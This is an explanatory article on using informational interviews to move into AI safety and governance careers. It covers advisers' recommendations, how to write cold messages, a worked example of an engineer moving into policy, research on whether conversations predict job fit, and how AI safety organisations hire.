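# Informational interviews as a way into AI safety and governance work

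## What an informational interview is and what career advisers recommend

An informational interview is a short conversation in which someone considering a line of work questions a person who already does it, without asking for a job. Americans also call it a coffee chat. CareerOneStop's *Informational interviews* describes it as research for a career decision rather than a way to get a job offer. *Informational Interviews*, from Virginia Tech's careers service, tells students to think of a journalist who interviews someone to learn.

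People come to AI safety (work to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm) and AI governance (the laws, policies and institutions that steer the technology) from many other occupations, and often they have never met anyone who does the job they are considering. Career advisers tell newcomers at any career stage to talk to several practitioners before committing to anything, mainly because a conversation may help them judge whether the work would suit them and may reveal requirements that employers leave out of job advertisements.

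The term "informational interview" comes from Richard Bolles, an Episcopal minister who wrote the job-hunting manual *What Color Is Your Parachute?*, first published in 1970. Harvard Magazine's *Dick Bolles continues to improve "What Color Is Your Parachute?"* reports that the book grew out of his efforts to help campus ministers who were losing their posts to budget cuts. In *What Color Is HR's Parachute*, an interview with Rosner (1998), Bolles credited the process to a mentor, John Crystal, and claimed credit only for the name. Some job hunters soon used it as a trick for getting in to see an employer, and the practice got a bad reputation. Bolles responded by advising job hunters to talk only to the person who does the work, one step below whoever has the power to hire.

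### How it differs from other career conversations

In a job interview, the employer has a vacancy to fill and asks most of the questions. The newcomer is also there to answer questions on a call with a career adviser. In *Sudhanshu Kasewa's quick takes*, Kasewa, an adviser, lists questions for such calls, including what the person's current job is like, what their default plan is and how urgently they need work. A practitioner knows one career from working in it, while an adviser has observed many.

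Mentoring lasts longer than an informational interview. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a US nonprofit that helps technical experts into government, matches each participant in its Career Accelerator with a mentor for a nine-month programme, according to La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon's AI policy Career Accelerator* (2026).

Informational interviews are hardest to distinguish from requests for a referral, a recommendation to an employer from someone the employer trusts. In *How to actually get a job*, 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that publishes a career guide and advises people individually, says that someone who already knows a person with the power to hire can ask openly for a meeting about opportunities. Someone who knows the person less well should ask for an informational interview and, having promised one, must not then ask for a job. If the conversation goes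 well, the newcomer may still ask for introductions to other people who might hire, which 80,000 Hours likens to getting a referral. Bolles's version is stricter, since it rules out hiring managers from the start. In both versions, promising not to ask for a job is useful because a practitioner who suspects a disguised application has good reason to talk like a recruiter.

### Where the conversations fall in a career decision

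In *How to find the right career for you*, 80,000 Hours asks readers to treat choosing a career as a series of experiments. Readers rank their options, list the uncertainties that would most change the ranking, and then test options before committing to one, starting with the tests that take the least time and effort. Much of what they are trying to estimate is personal fit, which is how well someone can expect to perform in a job compared with the typical person in it.

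| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Read career reviews and research, and ask AI chatbots what the jobs are like | 2–5 hours |
| Speak to one person who works in the area | 2 hours |
| Ask a friend for an outside view | 2 hours |
| Speak to three more practitioners and read one or two books | 20 hours |
| Do a project, such as volunteering, a side project or a round of job applications | 1–4 weeks |
| Take a work placement, an internship or a graduate degree | 2–24 months |

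The steps before the project, including all four conversations with practitioners, take 26–29 hours in total, well under a normal working week. The newcomer re-evaluates after each step and can drop an option at any point. 80,000 Hours gives the example of someone who wants to try out economics and makes the mistake of applying for a master's degree, when they could have learned a good deal from a textbook or a single course.

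Reading comes first so that a practitioner's half hour isn't wasted on facts that are already on a website. Conversation comes next because it can cover what career reviews tend to leave vague, especially how people spend an ordinary workday. 80,000 Hours reports that people routinely rule out whole areas, such as government, without being able to explain what anyone there does. One early conversation can correct that in an afternoon.

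80,000 Hours suggests asking practitioners which traits drive success in the field and then how the newcomer measures up, ideally putting these questions to someone who has recruited for such jobs. The suggestion is based on research into how employers select staff, and it is uncertain how far that research applies to an informal chat. The guide also warns readers against relying on any one expert's forecast of their chances and recommends averaging five or more, but a newcomer who follows the sequence exactly will have spoken to only four people.

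The newcomer stops testing when their best guess stops changing or the time set aside runs out. 80,000 Hours thinks months of investigation can be worthwhile for a commitment as big as medical school, while an easily reversible job needs much less.

### What other advisers recommend

Successif advises mid-career and senior professionals who want to work on reducing catastrophic risks from AI. Based on more than 400 sessions with over 200 people, it recommends networking out of curiosity and shared interest rather than for self-promotion. One job seeker it advised talked to about 100 people before getting a referral and finding a suitable role, though others talked to just a few. The 80,000 Hours sequence has only four conversations, but they are meant to help someone decide whether to pursue a path, and four may be enough for that.

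High Impact Professionals runs group programmes for experienced people who want careers that do more good. Giving What We Can's *High Impact Professionals* reports the organisation's own count of 88 career transitions as of 2025, across global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risks. In *Learnings from running programs for busy people* (2025), High Impact Professionals advises others who run such programmes to make networking easy. Its staff circulate a slide deck with every participant's short biography and goals. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety and governance, has offered online speed networking with eight-minute one-to-one conversations, advertised in its *Networking for impact in AI Safety*. These conversations are long enough for participants to find out whom to talk to again, but not to hear how someone spends a working week. Both arrangements can lead to an informational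 interview, but neither is one. Another career adviser, Probably Good, teaches informational interviewing by name in *How to (actually) get a job that makes a difference*, a 90-minute workshop for people seeking high-impact jobs, especially in AI safety.

The most specific advice for US policy comes from the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Its guide to getting a job in Congress, part of its *Policy Career Guides*, has a section on informational interviews and recommends talking to people adjacent to Congress before talking to current staffers. In *How to make the most of your summer in DC*, a Horizon guide for interns, Gordon (2026) recommends building a networking strategy around one-to-one coffee chats and using large events mainly to set them up. Gordon thinks the best people to ask about a path are those who hold the kind of role the newcomer hopes to have in two or three years.

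80,000 Hours also suggests an alternative to one-on-one coffee meetings. The chapter *How to network towards a more fulfilling career*, in the 2026 edition of its guide, proposes that readers consider hosting a two-hour gathering on a weekday evening to see 10–15 friends and strangers at once. The host starts with five good friends who promise to come, then adds others. This is sensible for someone with connections to maintain. But a newcomer who knows no practitioners has none to invite, and a host with a dozen guests can hardly question one of them for half an hour, so the gathering is a poor substitute for the conversations in the sequence of tests.

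### Three routes to a conversation

The easiest way to get an informational interview is through an introduction. 80,000 Hours makes many of these, according to Michelle Hutchinson's *How to have high impact conversations* (2024). Its advisers speak to about 1,500 people a year and consider on each call whether to introduce the person to a practitioner, whom they call a "specialist". Occasionally they introduce someone to a hiring manager. More often, 80,000 Hours wants the specialist to describe the job from day to day, explain how they got into it, or share knowledge that outsiders struggle to find. It also sees a benefit if meeting a real person makes a sector feel attainable. It advises specialists to be clear about the limits of their expertise, to flag where others in the field disagree, and not to underrate a plain account of how they got where they are. One person who had several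 of these conversations said the seemingly generic career stories were surprisingly helpful, because incidental details showed who was entering a field and how.

Friends and former colleagues can also make introductions if they know what to look for. 80,000 Hours recommends describing the desired job to them in one sentence, and being too specific rather than too vague. "A job in software", for example, is too broad for a friend to know whom to suggest.

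EA Global, a series of conferences for people involved in effective altruism, offers another way in. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of helping others using evidence and reason, and AI risk is among its main concerns. Attendees use an app called Swapcard to find one another and book one-on-one meetings, which usually last about 30 minutes. EA Global mostly serves people with a few years' involvement, and 80,000 Hours points beginners to the smaller EAGx events. The format removes the awkwardness of approaching a stranger, though some attendees dispute whether back-to-back meetings are the best use of a conference.

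Nanda and Jones (2025), in *Advice for Sending Cold Messages to Busy People at EAG*, call cold messages normal and encouraged at EA Global. As an undergraduate at her first EA Global, Jones wrote to an expert on covid and China, and the advice she got led her to apply for a year in Taiwan instead of China, which then stayed closed. Talking to UK civil servants later led her to drop her plan to join the foreign office.

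The remaining option is a cold message, an email or direct message to someone the sender has never met and has no introduction to. Zershaaneh, who collected networking tips from advisers at 80,000 Hours, acknowledges that these are less likely to get a reply. People one or two career steps ahead of the sender are often easier to get a meeting with than leading experts. Gordon adds that a cold email in Washington is fairly likely to work if the sender mentions a shared university, home state or policy area.

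### What to put in the message

Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, gets more meeting requests at conferences than he has time for. He reads each one to estimate how much good the conversation would do, and he and Jones recommend a structure that includes only the information he needs to make that estimate.

The message opens with one or two sentences on the sender's current job or studies and recent history. Details are worth including only when the recipient can interpret them. For example, having worked with a particular interpretability researcher (someone who studies the inner workings of AI models) means a lot to another interpretability researcher but nothing to a molecular biologist.

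The sender next gives one to three pieces of evidence that helping them is likely to be worthwhile. These can be formal credentials, a personal project, a prize or a steady record of self-study, which Nanda and Jones see as a sign of conscientiousness. They admit that this part can feel like bragging and suggest apologising briefly for the directness.

The sender then says what they want help with, in a paragraph at most. A pending decision, such as which of two job offers to accept, works best because the recipient can see how advice would lead to a result. If it isn't obvious why this recipient is the right person to ask, the sender explains in a sentence or two. The message ends with at least one concrete question, which shows that the sender has already thought about the problem and lets the recipient judge whether they can answer it. A sender who has read the recipient's work should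 mention that and explain why a conversation is still necessary. Otherwise they may spend the half hour on ideas the recipient has already explained better in writing.

All this reflects the preferences of one very busy person in a community that openly ranks requests by impact. A congressional staffer may care more about a home-state connection. Nanda and Jones say that less busy people require much less effort.

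### A worked example

Suppose a software engineer in Ohio is considering AI policy. She begins with the reading that 80,000 Hours recommends in *Many AI policy careers won't matter* (2026), which includes Horizon's collection of more than 100 guides to US policy work. She also takes a tip from an engineer who made the same move and who, in TechCongress' *How Can Engineers Break Into Tech Policy?* (2025), urges others to write early and often, however rough the drafts. She writes a two-page memo. Then she picks a former engineer who joined a Senate office two years ago and has no say in hiring, and sends this:

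> Hello Dana. I'm a software engineer in Columbus with six years in payment systems, and I'm thinking of moving into AI policy. I write our outage reports at work, and last month I drew on that for a short memo on how AI companies should report security incidents (link). By March I need to decide whether to aim for Congress or think tanks. I read your article about leaving engineering for the Senate, and I still wonder how much of your week draws on your technical background. Would you have 20 minutes for a call this month? I'm not asking about openings.

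The last sentence is an addition to Nanda and Jones's template. It contains the promise she must then keep under the 80,000 Hours rule.

Dana agrees, and the engineer prepares five questions:

1. What did you do last week, day by day?
2. What do people who do well in your job have in common, and which of those things would you doubt in me?
3. How did you get in, and would the same route work now?
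4. What piece of writing would an office like yours want to see from an engineer?
5. What could I try in the next month that would show me whether I'd be bad at this?

The fourth question has a different answer in each place she is considering. Gordon notes that a strong letter to a constituent is more useful for a congressional job than a ten-page research paper, while think tanks often expect a policy brief or blog post. The fifth helps her prepare for the next step, the project of one to four weeks. She sends the list a day ahead, which one practitioner commenting on Hutchinson's post called extremely useful, even if the list is only a couple of bullet points.

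She closes by asking whether Dana recommends talking to anyone else about moving from engineering to Congress. Gordon thinks this may be the most important question in any coffee chat, and Zershaaneh suggests asking it even of people who decline to meet. University careers staff are warier. WashU's *Networking 101 for Government, Policy & Social Impact Careers* tells students that a contact may offer to introduce them to others or flag their application, but that "asking is not cool". The engineer can follow both pieces of advice by asking only for a name and letting Dana offer any introduction.

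If Dana had not answered the first message, the engineer could have sent one reminder, but no more. After the call, the engineer sends a thank-you email that mentions something she learned, and she notes the main points beside Dana's name in a spreadsheet. She writes again when she has news, for instance that she rewrote the memo as Dana suggested. She also revises her ranking. If Dana's week was mostly constituent mail and scheduling, and that sounds dull to the engineer, she moves think tanks up the list and next writes to someone who works at one.

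## Whether a conversation can show that the work suits you

When the engineer in Ohio moves think tanks up her list because Dana's week sounds dull, she is predicting that she would find Dana's job dull, not that she would be bad at it. People use "fit" for both enjoyment and performance, although 80,000 Hours defines personal fit by performance alone. An excellent grantmaker may dislike the work, and someone who loves policy writing may never produce a memo that a legislator uses.

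The case for answering either question by talking to practitioners has four premises:

1. Outsiders picture the job wrongly.
2. Practitioners describe it accurately.
3. What practitioners describe predicts how the newcomer would experience the work, or perform in it.
4. Talking costs less than other ways of finding out.

The third premise is the weakest, and it is much weaker for performance than for enjoyment.

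### Whether outsiders are wrong and practitioners are right

According to 80,000 Hours, people who think about becoming a professor tend to imagine lecturing in a tweed jacket rather than spending hours alone with papers, grant applications and university admin. This matters because 80,000 Hours considers engaging hour-to-hour work the biggest predictor of job satisfaction.

Some newcomers already know what the job is like. A machine learning engineer who wants to join the safety team at their own company has few misconceptions to correct, and reading may be enough for others. Newcomers can test their understanding by writing down, before the first call, how they think a practitioner spends the week. If the first two practitioners describe roughly that week, they don't need to ask a third.

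Survivorship bias weakens the second premise, since newcomers usually hear only from people who stayed. 80,000 Hours cites a headhunting firm that looked at 20,000 placements and told the Financial Times that about 40% of senior hires were gone within 18 months. Anyone who questioned only the remaining 60% would miss many of the people the job didn't suit. Those who stayed can also be wrong about why they did. They might all credit persistence, for example, when the people who left may have been just as persistent. Newcomers can address this by asking each practitioner for the name of someone who quit.

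Practitioners may also promote their field. Many people in AI safety think the work is urgent and want more people to do it, so they have a motive to make it sound appealing even when they aren't hiring. A factual question such as "What did you do last Tuesday?" is harder to answer with a sales pitch than "Do you like your job?"

Finally, descriptions go out of date. 80,000 Hours advertises its guide with the warning that the job market is about to change more than it has in a generation. As AI takes over parts of the work, an engineer who left a lab two years ago may describe writing code all day, when former colleagues now spend their days checking code that AI wrote. Accounts from people who quit are often the oldest, which limits their value. According to Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy*, the person to ask about a cruise is someone who has just got off the boat, and the same applies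 to jobs.

### Predicting enjoyment

*The surprising power of neighborly advice* (Gilbert and colleagues, 2009) provides the best evidence that a stranger's experience can predict one's own, from two experiments on undergraduates. National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger* describes both. In the first, 33 women each went on a five-minute speed date with one of eight men. Some predicted how much they would enjoy the date from the man's photograph and a profile, which included details such as his hometown and favourite film, according to Time. Others saw only how another woman had rated a date with the same man, on a scale of 1 to 100. The gap between predicted and actual enjoyment was half as large for the women who used another woman's rating. The published analysis covers 25 women, probably because the first to meet each man had no earlier rating to use.

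In the second experiment, 88 students each wrote a story that they believed would be used to assign them a positive, neutral or negative personality type. The researchers assigned everyone the negative type. Students who had predicted their feelings from another student's reaction to the same result were off by 63% less than students who had read descriptions of the types.

Most of the women who went on the speed dates did not expect these results. 75% thought the profile and photograph would have given them the better prediction, and 84% thought they would for a future date.

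The first experiment may have a flaw. After making her prediction but before the date, every woman saw both the profile and the rating. If the rating influenced how she felt about the man, the experiment would overstate the accuracy of predictions based on ratings.

A job also differs from a speed date in more important ways. The women were predicting their reaction to the same man, whereas a newcomer will have a different manager and team from the practitioner's, probably for years. Gilbert's general answer, quoted in the Harvard Gazette's *Do you know what makes you happy?* (2009), is that people overestimate how much they differ from one another. That is plausible for reactions to insults and first dates, but less plausible for reactions to eight hours of reading draft legislation, which some people love. A newcomer can get some idea of how much tastes matter by comparing practitioners'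 reports. If four practitioners find the same task tedious, the newcomer probably will too, but if they split evenly, their reports are little help in predicting how a fifth person would feel.

Eggleston, Wilson and colleagues (2015), in *Predicting what we will like*, found that asking a stranger can be as good as asking a friend, although people expect friends to be the better guide. A newcomer who has to rely on cold messages therefore seems to lose little by not knowing the practitioner.

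Getting people to use what they hear is harder. Gilbert's participants had either the description or the other person's reaction when they made their predictions, but an informational interview supplies both. Walsh and Ayton (2009), in *My Imagination vs. Your Feelings*, tested that combination by asking 639 people, nearly all students, to imagine a diagnosis of kidney disease and predict their happiness a year later. Real patients had reported an average happiness of 6.5 on a scale of 1 to 9.

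| What respondents learned | Average prediction |
|---|---|
| Only the description of the illness and its treatment | 3.83 |
| The description and the patients' average | 4.36 |
| Only the patients' average | 5.69 |

Showing people only the patients' average happiness rating closed about 70% of the gap between predictions based on a description alone and the patients' own rating, but showing them the description as well closed only about 20%. In further experiments, raising the number of patients behind the average from 10 to 1,000 did not change how much people discounted it. None of the respondents developed the illness, so Walsh and Ayton had to assume that patients' happiness was the right benchmark. They still suggest that telling job applicants how happy current employees are, alongside information about the job, could improve applicants' predictions.

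A newcomer can apply this by asking each practitioner, "How much did you enjoy last week, out of ten?" They can write down the answers, use the average as a first estimate of how much they would enjoy the work, and adjust it only for a specific reason. Without numbers, they are likely to listen politely to what practitioners enjoy and then go back to relying on their imagination.

### What happens when employers describe jobs honestly

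A realistic job preview is a deliberately balanced account of a job, including the bad parts, that an employer gives to applicants or new recruits. It resembles the useful part of an informational interview, and researchers have tested it in many randomised field experiments. *Too Legit to Quit?* (Solove, 2015) summarises four meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. The figures are correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one.

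Previews lowered people's initial expectations, with correlations from −0.12 to −0.18. Their effects on later outcomes were smaller. Correlations with staff turnover ranged from −0.04 to −0.09. The two available estimates for job satisfaction were 0.06 and −0.01, and those for performance were 0.03 and 0.05. If half of all recruits had a preview and half of all recruits left, a correlation of −0.07 would mean that about 46.5% of recruits with a preview left, compared with 53.5% of those without one. Solove's own study of call-centre workers found no significant effect on turnover.

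These results support the first premise, since candid information corrects inflated expectations. They cast some doubt on the third, because satisfaction should rise more than it did if honest descriptions helped people choose work they liked.

It is also unclear whether previews lead unsuited people to drop out. Solove reports that two of the meta-analyses found that more applicants withdrew from recruitment after a preview. Phillips (1998), in *Effects of realistic job previews on multiple organizational outcomes*, pooled 40 studies and found that fewer did.

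There are two reasons to expect more from an informational interview than from a job preview. First, previews reach people who have already applied for a job or even started it, when changing direction is harder, while newcomers may still be choosing between fields. Second, an informational interview is a conversation, and QIC-WD's *Realistic Job Previews*, a summary for child welfare agencies, notes that face-to-face previews reduce overall turnover more than written or video ones. It still calls the effects of previews on retention and performance very modest.

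### Predicting performance

The 80,000 Hours advice to ask practitioners which traits drive success is based on a meta-analysis of hundreds of staff-selection studies spanning a century. The table shows some of the correlations with later job performance that the guide lists, and the right-hand column adds the closest equivalent a newcomer could try.

| Employer's method | Correlation | Nearest equivalent for a newcomer |
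|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.42 | Ask several practitioners to rate evidence of the same traits |
| Job knowledge test | 0.40 | Work through a course's exercises |
| Biographical data | 0.38 | Compare their record with those of people who succeeded |
| Work sample | 0.33 | Do a small piece of the work and have a practitioner mark it |
| Unstructured interview | 0.19 | Chat to a practitioner and ask for an overall impression |
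| Years of experience | 0.07 | Count relevant years |

The advice draws on structured interviews and biographical data. 80,000 Hours says these predict best, though in its own figures, job knowledge tests rank slightly above biographical data.

But these correlations are for employers scoring candidates. In a structured interview, the employer decides in advance which traits matter, asks candidates about them and rates their answers. In an informational interview, the newcomer asks most of the questions and nobody rates the answers. The practitioner has usually seen none of the newcomer's work, has no other candidates to compare them with, and may not want to be rude. This makes an informational interview closer to an unstructured job interview, which has a correlation of 0.19, and probably worse, because an employer at least sets out to judge the candidate.

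A newcomer can learn from a practitioner which traits the work requires. Someone who has recruited for the role may know that good policy staff write fast and tolerate heavy criticism of their drafts. The newcomer still has to find out whether they can do either, and if they ask "Do you think I could?" after 20 minutes, the answer will mostly reflect how well they come across. Showing the practitioner a memo gives them something to judge. Even then, the practitioner's idea of what drives success may be too specific to their own workplace. 80,000 Hours mentions a study of star investment analysts whose rankings tended to fall after another firm hired them away, which suggests that part of their success had come from their old team.

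Averaging five or more predictions, as 80,000 Hours advises, reduces only the errors that differ from one adviser to the next. Averaging five predictions cuts the typical error to about 45% of a single adviser's if the errors are independent, but only to about 77% if they have a correlation of 0.5 with one another. Some correlation is likely when all five advisers hear the same self-description and work in the same small field. The newcomer can reduce it by choosing advisers from different organisations and showing them different pieces of work.

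Even employers' best methods for predicting performance are often wrong, and they cover only the next couple of years. So one practitioner's enthusiasm or doubts are a poor basis for deciding whether to pursue a path.

### Studies of informational interviews

Few researchers have studied informational interviewing directly, and those who have mostly studied students. *Networking and informational interviewing* (Young, 2025) cites Kanar (2023) for the finding that the interviews raise students' networking self-efficacy (their confidence in their ability to network). That is useful to a shy newcomer, but it isn't evidence about whether they would enjoy the work or do it well.

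For *The Impact of Informational Interviewing on Occupational Engagement and Career Development*, Rettew (2011) assigned first-year students at the University of Kansas eight interviews over a semester. The final comparison was between 15 of these students and 21 who did none. The interviewing group gained more on all six measures, which included confidence in making career decisions and satisfaction with their degree subject, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Career confidence, for example, rose by 12.2 points in the interviewing group and 7.3 in the other, and Rettew calculated that a study would need 112 participants to detect a difference of that size reliably. The groups were not randomly assigned and differed in age, ethnicity and college credits. Rettew did not follow the students into jobs, so the dissertation can't show whether the interviews led anyone to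 work that suited them.

A larger study, *Informational interviews help undergraduate students at the mid-point of non-specialist STEM degrees* (Lexis, Thomas and colleagues, 2021), had no control group. Australian students interviewed someone in their preferred career for 10% of a course grade. Of the 87 who reported how their interest had changed, 74% were more interested afterwards, 26% felt the same, and nobody was less interested. Lexis and colleagues treat this as a success, but it is an odd result for a test of fit. If each student had even a one-in-twenty chance of being put off, there would be only about a 1% chance that none of them was. Perhaps the students already knew their fields well, or perhaps practitioners were encouraging and students wrote what they thought a marker wanted to read. In an earlier study by Plakhotnik, which Lexis and colleagues cite, 26% of human resource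 management students decided against the company or industry they had looked into. So these conversations can put people off, though neither study shows whether those who changed their minds were right to.

### Trying the work instead

A short project is a direct test of enjoyment, because the newcomer does some of the work and notices whether they want to carry on. It also produces something a practitioner can judge. But it can take one to four weeks, and a project done alone doesn't include a manager or meetings. Conversations are better for learning about those.

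Trial applications are better evidence about performance than conversations are. 80,000 Hours recommends applying to lots of jobs as an experiment because it thinks employers are usually best placed to predict who will do well. Some employers set a work test, a timed sample task that they use to compare applicants, and a newcomer can learn a good deal from spending an afternoon on one. An offer is strong evidence of fit, but a rejection is much weaker evidence of poor fit, since it may only mean that someone else was better.

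The fourth premise therefore holds for enjoyment, because an hour's conversation can replace part of a project as a test of whether the engineer would like the work. Talking also takes less effort than a project as a test of performance, but mainly because it provides less information. The engineer would learn most about performance from Dana by having her mark the memo.

### When ten hours of conversation are worth it

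Suppose a think tank offers the engineer a three-month fellowship, about 500 hours of work, and she wonders whether to spend ten hours talking to practitioners first. The numbers here are invented.

She thinks there is a 30% chance that the work wouldn't suit her. In that case, she would count the 500 hours as wasted, and she gives the conversations a 20% chance of revealing the poor fit in time for her to decline. If the work would suit her, there is also a 5% chance that the conversations wrongly put her off, a loss she values at 400 hours.

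- Expected hours saved by avoiding a bad fellowship: 0.30 × 0.20 × 500 = 30
- Expected hours lost by declining a good one: 0.70 × 0.05 × 400 = 14
- Hours spent on the conversations: 10

She comes out six hours ahead, so the conversations are barely worth having. If they had only a 10% chance of exposing a bad match, she would lose nine hours. She would also lose nine if a bad fellowship would waste only 250 hours, because she would leave early or learn something from it. If she were already 95% sure that the work would suit her, she would lose 24 hours and should accept without having the conversations. They are worth more when the commitment is longer. With 1,000 hours at stake and everything else unchanged, she gains 36. The calculation leaves out any effect on her chances of getting hired elsewhere.

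She doesn't have to commit to all ten hours at once. After each conversation, she can ask whether anything she might plausibly hear in the next one would change her decision. If not, she should stop, even if she has hours left. This is close to the 80,000 Hours rule of stopping when the best guess stops changing, but that rule can mislead someone whose contacts all know one another. Five of Dana's friends might agree about Congress because they all stayed there. Before trusting a settled guess, the engineer should talk to at least one person who left recently and one whom Dana didn't suggest.

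She may still be very unsure when she stops interviewing people. 80,000 Hours warns against confusing the right decision with one that feels certain. If more conversations wouldn't change her mind, the next way to test whether the work suits her is to do the fellowship.

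## What conversations reveal about hiring and whether they help people get jobs

Ten hours of conversations might also help the engineer get a job, whether or not they show that the work suits her. A practitioner might tell her about requirements that job advertisements leave out, mention an unadvertised job, or recommend her to an employer. The practitioner might also form a good opinion of her, which could help if she later applied to the same organisation.

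| How a conversation could help | What evidence would show it | Whom to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Information | People do better after talking to practitioners who have no influence over the employer | Anyone who knows how the employer chooses, including someone who has left |
| Impression | Employers prefer applicants their staff have met to equally good strangers | Someone at the organisation the newcomer wants to join |
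| Referral or unadvertised job | People get jobs they could not have found or won without the contact | Someone whose judgement employers trust |

Statistics about networking usually mix all three. 80,000 Hours reports that 30–50% of workers say they found their current job through a referral, but notes that referred applicants often come from a better pool. People with good connections may have done well anyway, so the figure doesn't show how much the engineer would improve her chances by making more connections.

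### Context and other tacit requirements

One field-builder (someone who works on bringing people into AI safety) says experienced professionals often fail to get jobs in the field because they lack context, meaning familiarity with its concepts, organisations and disagreements. They typically take an introductory course, decide to change career and apply for selective jobs. Employers turn them down early without explaining why, sometimes for posts more junior than their experience would suggest.

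The field-builder's account of context includes concepts such as recursive self-improvement (AI systems making better AI systems), books such as *Superintelligence* and *The Precipice*, and the field's best-known thinkers and critics. It also includes some history, such as why many AI safety organisations now keep their distance from effective altruism. Volunteering or writing on the field's forums counts too.

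According to the same account, context matters most for field-building, broad policy and strategy research, theoretical technical research, management, and fundraising from donors within the field. It matters less for experimental technical research, communications, operations, and specialist work such as information security. The list mainly describes organisations with roots in effective altruism, so a Senate office would probably care about little of that context.

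One skilled professional applied to be chief of staff at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, and didn't understand why the application failed in the first round. Soon afterwards, the applicant went to EA Global and told the field-builder, "Oh, I get it now." A few days among practitioners evidently made the rejection easier to understand, but the applicant may have been wrong about the reason, since plenty of people with context are also turned down for sought-after jobs. A conference also includes talks and many meetings, so the story is weak evidence of what one conversation can do.

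A hiring manager at a small AI safety and governance group wants applicants to care about having an impact, take AI risk seriously and think that powerful AI may arrive fairly soon, but doesn't mind whether they know the field's people, events or vocabulary. For example, an applicant should understand that AI might advance very quickly but doesn't need to know that insiders call this "takeoff speed". The manager has deliberately tried to hire outsiders and admits that this may be unusual.

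Newcomers can learn the core ideas without talking to a practitioner. 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025) reports the views of 38 people running organisations working to make advanced AI go well. Several said that a BlueDot course or a fellowship can give applicants enough context for jobs outside technical research, if they are talented or have one to three years of relevant experience. Senior jobs can require more. A grantmaker may need to know the weaknesses of rival strategies and who already funds them.

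Conversations reveal more where employers disagree about what they want. In 2026, senior staff at AI safety organisations gave seven interviews and one written reply about hiring for generalist roles, such as operations and research management. Some put commitment to the mission first because they thought a recruit could learn the rest. Others put professional skill first, reasoning that anyone who accepts the field's pay has already shown commitment. An applicant with an excellent record in another industry might therefore impress one manager but not another, even if their job advertisements looked the same. The engineer could ask someone who works at an organisation which quality its hiring manager puts first, but she would have to ask again at the next organisation.

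Some of what employers want is hard to teach in a conversation. MATS Research, which runs a fellowship for AI safety researchers, held 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. It found that many technically strong candidates for governance jobs don't understand how government works, and that much of this knowledge comes only from mentorships and internships. Dana could tell the engineer that a Senate office needs people with a sense of political timing, but she couldn't teach the engineer that sense in 20 minutes.

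Field-builders are worth asking about a job, as well as the people who do it. According to *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI*, important knowledge about the field's talent needs is often kept in unpublished documents or passed between field-builders at EA Global conferences. A field-builder may therefore know more than any one practitioner about which kinds of applicant are scarce.

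### How AI safety organisations choose people

The people MATS interviewed trusted their own experience of working with a candidate, or a strong endorsement from a colleague whose judgement they knew, more than credentials, interviews or even publications. A shortage of senior supervisors made them especially anxious to avoid hiring mistakes.

A half-hour conversation can't produce that kind of endorsement. The interviewees gave little weight to generic praise from professors, and even a three-month fellowship was often too short to show whether a researcher could work without close supervision. After one call, Dana could say that the engineer seemed thoughtful and well informed. That might get the engineer's application read more closely, but employers want to hear from someone who has seen her work. The call would be more valuable if it led to a fellowship or a small contract, where someone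 could see that work.

Connections also matter for generalist roles. Of the people who answered questions about these roles in 2026, four said that personal connections were the most common way of hiring, and all but one of the others implied it. Some organisations had tried open hiring rounds but attracted few applicants, or applicants who knew too little about the field. AI has made written applications less useful, because almost anyone can now easily produce a polished one. However, most of these organisations did field-building or governance. The interviewers were also trying to enter the field themselves, and acknowledged that this might bias them towards seeing barriers.

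Estimates of how many jobs are filled without an open hiring round are guesses. The field-builder who wrote about context would not be surprised if 30–50% of paid roles were filled this way. Another observer of the field's hiring guesses that the share is more than 80% for senior posts and about 20% for junior ones. If the senior figure is exactly 80%, the two guesses are consistent when between a sixth and a half of all hires are senior.

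Some people get these jobs without a referral, by turning volunteer work into a paid post or raising money for their own projects. The field-builder says that applying only to open rounds roughly halves a person's chances. But even if half of all jobs were closed to outside applications, that would hold only for someone with as good a chance in closed rounds as in open ones. A newcomer's chances are almost certainly worse in closed rounds, and a few conversations may not change that.

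### Getting hired without connections

Plenty of people get AI safety jobs through cold applications. Many organisations use several rounds of selection, including paid work tests that staff mark without knowing who the applicant is. A friend on the staff can't influence this marking, but a practitioner can tell an applicant beforehand what good work looks like. For operations jobs, the 2026 interviewees relied most on work tests, whatever they thought about context.

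Public work can also make up for a lack of connections. The leaders 80,000 Hours surveyed strongly urged applicants to publish projects, blog posts and videos, because employers need evidence that they can do the work. They also recommended getting to know people, especially in Washington. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports that managers most need people who can lead work independently and who care deeply about AI risk. A few impressive projects can show this as well as years of experience can.

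When 80,000 Hours advertised for a web engineer, one applicant, who was still in high school, sent in a redesigned version of a quiz on its website and immediately became one of the top couple of candidates. The organisation's former chief executive also benefited from showing his work. After he stepped down, few opportunities came his way until he began publishing research on AI, which brought several job offers within months. His existing reputation probably helped people notice the research, but it had not been enough on its own.

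The engineer therefore has to weigh conversations against more applications. 80,000 Hours estimates that, in the labour market generally, a typical response to a job-board listing has about a 1% chance of success. Suppose she plans 30 applications at two hours each and has ten hours to spare. If the outcomes are independent, the 30 applications give her about a 26% chance of at least one job, and using the spare hours for five more would raise that to about 30%. Using them for conversations would help as much if it raised her chance on each of the original 30 from 1% to about 1.17%. That seems achievable if she is making the same mistake in every application, but less so if her applications are already good.

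### Experiments in other labour markets

Experiments outside AI safety provide better evidence of the effects of conversations and contacts. The one closest to an informational interview, *Meet Your Future* (Alfonsi, Namubiru and Spaziani, 2024), studied 1,111 vocational students in Uganda who were about to graduate. It randomly assigned 60% of them to phone calls with a successful worker in their trade. The programme arranged three calls, and pairs spoke an average of 2.6 times while it ran, for 51 minutes each time.

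The students' first jobs paid on average 14% of what they had predicted. The calls reduced the lowest wage they would accept by 32% and made them 25% less likely to turn down an offer while looking for a first job. Three months after graduation, the share who were working or looking for work was 27% higher among students who had the calls than in the control group. They earned no more than the control group at that point, but 18% more after a year.

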